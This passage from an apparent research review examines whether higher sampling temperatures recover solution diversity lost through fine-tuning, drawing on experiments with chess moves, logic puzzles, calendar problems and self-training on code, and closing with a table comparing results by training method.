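The fine-tuned model gained about an eighth as much entropy as the original, and its second gain was barely distinguishable from zero. Qwen3-8B had already been through other training after pretraining, so the comparison measures only the effect of this fine-tuning.

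The small gains would be expected if the model had become almost certain of its moves. Suppose the original model gives two good moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. Raising the temperature from T = 0.3 to T = 1.3 increases the second move's probability from 21% to 42%. If fine-tuning changes the original probabilities to 99.99% and 0.01%, the second move still has only 0.08% at T = 1.3. Its share of the two moves' combined probability would reach 10% only at about T = 4.2, where other tokens would probably far outweigh both moves unless the sampler allowed only legal moves.

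Entropy rises with more varied bad moves as well as good ones, so the original model's larger gain does not mean that a higher temperature led it to more winning moves. A different experiment gives better evidence that good moves had become rare. When Sha and colleagues trained a model on all the best moves in each position instead of one, it kept more variety at comparable accuracy. In reasoning mode, it was about as accurate on positions from the training data as the model trained on single moves, whose play was almost deterministic. The good moves were therefore missing largely because the training examples left them out, and including them in the training data was more effective than raising the sampling temperature afterwards.

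### When changing the question works better

On many problems with several solutions, models favour one of them. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) studied this in six open-weight models, using logic puzzles with two to six solutions. They measured breadth, which is 100% when a model's valid answers are spread evenly over all the solutions. If a puzzle has four solutions and one of them makes up 70% of the valid answers, with the rest split evenly, breadth is 48%.

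In the three models sampled at higher temperatures, an increase of 0.25 raised breadth by 2 to 7 points on puzzles written in symbols. For the four-solution puzzle, a 5-point gain would mean the favourite solution's share fell from 70% to about 66%. A larger temperature increase left two of the three models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, with almost no valid answers.

The models could still find solutions that they rarely gave. On puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave their least common solution in only 4% to 10% of answers. When Hou and Tang added clues that ruled out the other five, the models found it at least 95% of the time. The clues also made the puzzles easier, so this result does not show that the models could have found the solution as readily without them.

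Shuffling the puzzle's labels and clues before each attempt gave much larger gains, again without adding facts. It raised breadth by 28 to 43 points in all six models. In the three models sampled at higher temperatures, breadth was 27 to 34 points higher with shuffling than at the highest tested temperature that preserved validity. Telling the model to choose a solution at random had almost no effect.

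Hou and Tang explain the favourites by the order in which a search would find them. A typical search starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, tries those values in the order listed, and stops at the first complete solution. Making the tokens slightly more random mostly preserves that order, while shuffling changes which solution comes first. On new puzzles, all six models' answers matched this kind of search more often than they matched one that takes the items in name order. But the tests did not settle whether the models start with the item that has the fewest possible values or the one mentioned most often in the clues. The rule also leaves many answers unexplained, and it may not describe what happens inside the model.

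Shuffling did not help on calendar problems, because the models' favourite answer was usually the earliest available time, wherever it appeared in the text. Telling the models to consider the times in a random order increased breadth by 14 to 53 points, but four of the six models lost too many valid answers to pass the test that had been set in advance.

These experiments also give some evidence about which stage of training causes the concentration. They compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think from after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The model already favoured particular solutions after supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR added no clear further change. DPO seemed to strengthen the preference, but its checkpoint also came with a different system prompt, and the effect was no longer clear when the prompt was held fixed. The comparison did not include a pretrained checkpoint, so the preference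 may predate all three stages.

### Hot samples as training data

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a higher temperature can help. The researchers sampled Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems that it rarely solved. At T = 1.5, the model consistently solved more of them without a severe loss of quality.

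Raising the temperature helped a lot on a story-planning task. The model wrote 16 plans for the next part of a book, and each plan was scored by how much it lowered the perplexity of the author's actual text. At the standard temperature, at least one plan lowered perplexity by 5% or more for 1,921 of 6,295 passages. At T = 1.5, the number rose to 5,326. Asking the model to list different approaches first raised it only to about 2,800. But 5% was the lowest of three thresholds, and readers would not necessarily prefer a plan that makes the author's words easier to predict.

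Gurung and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct programs. If hot sampling finds useful methods, training on the results should make those methods more common. They tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, keeping only problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
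| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 samples at T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| 64 samples at T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 samples, each following a different listed approach | 1.8% | 17.5% |

Training on samples drawn at a higher temperature raised pass@64 by nearly 3 points, and taking 16 times as many samples added nothing. Training on samples that followed different approaches from a list raised it by 12 points. Pass@64 still reached 14.8% when only the incorrect programs from those samples were kept. So on these problems, the model could describe and try approaches that it seldom took when sampled at a higher temperature.

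### Results by training method and kind of loss

| Experiment | Training | What was rare | Effect of more heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | RLVR | Any correct answer | Slight gain, still below the base model |
| Slocum and colleagues | DPO | Any correct answer | Gain on hard problems at large k, loss on medium ones |
| Sha and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Alternative moves | Very small gain |
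| d'Aliberti and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed | Correct answers and other modes | Gain in both, lower accuracy |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 | Mixed | Other modes | No clear gain for Grok, collapse for Kimi |
| Hou and Tang | Mixed | Other valid solutions | Small gain, then invalid answers |
| Gurung and colleagues | Mixed | Correct programs, useful plans | Gain in both |

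Only two studies, by Yue and colleagues and by Sha and colleagues, compared the trained model at higher temperatures with the model it was trained from, and only Yue and colleagues used a true base model. In both studies, raising the temperature reduced the difference between the two models only slightly. The experiments with clearer gains had no such comparison, so some of those gains could have come from replacing a temperature that was too low for the number of attempts.

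The table cannot show that one kind of training is easier to reverse than another, because each method appears with different models, tasks and measures. The RLVR test, for example, concerned problems the model had stopped solving, while the supervised test concerned moves it had stopped making. The failures had different causes. The game-playing model gave one move such a high probability that the tested temperatures barely affected its choice. For Kimi K3, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b, the text became incoherent before higher temperatures had added much variety.
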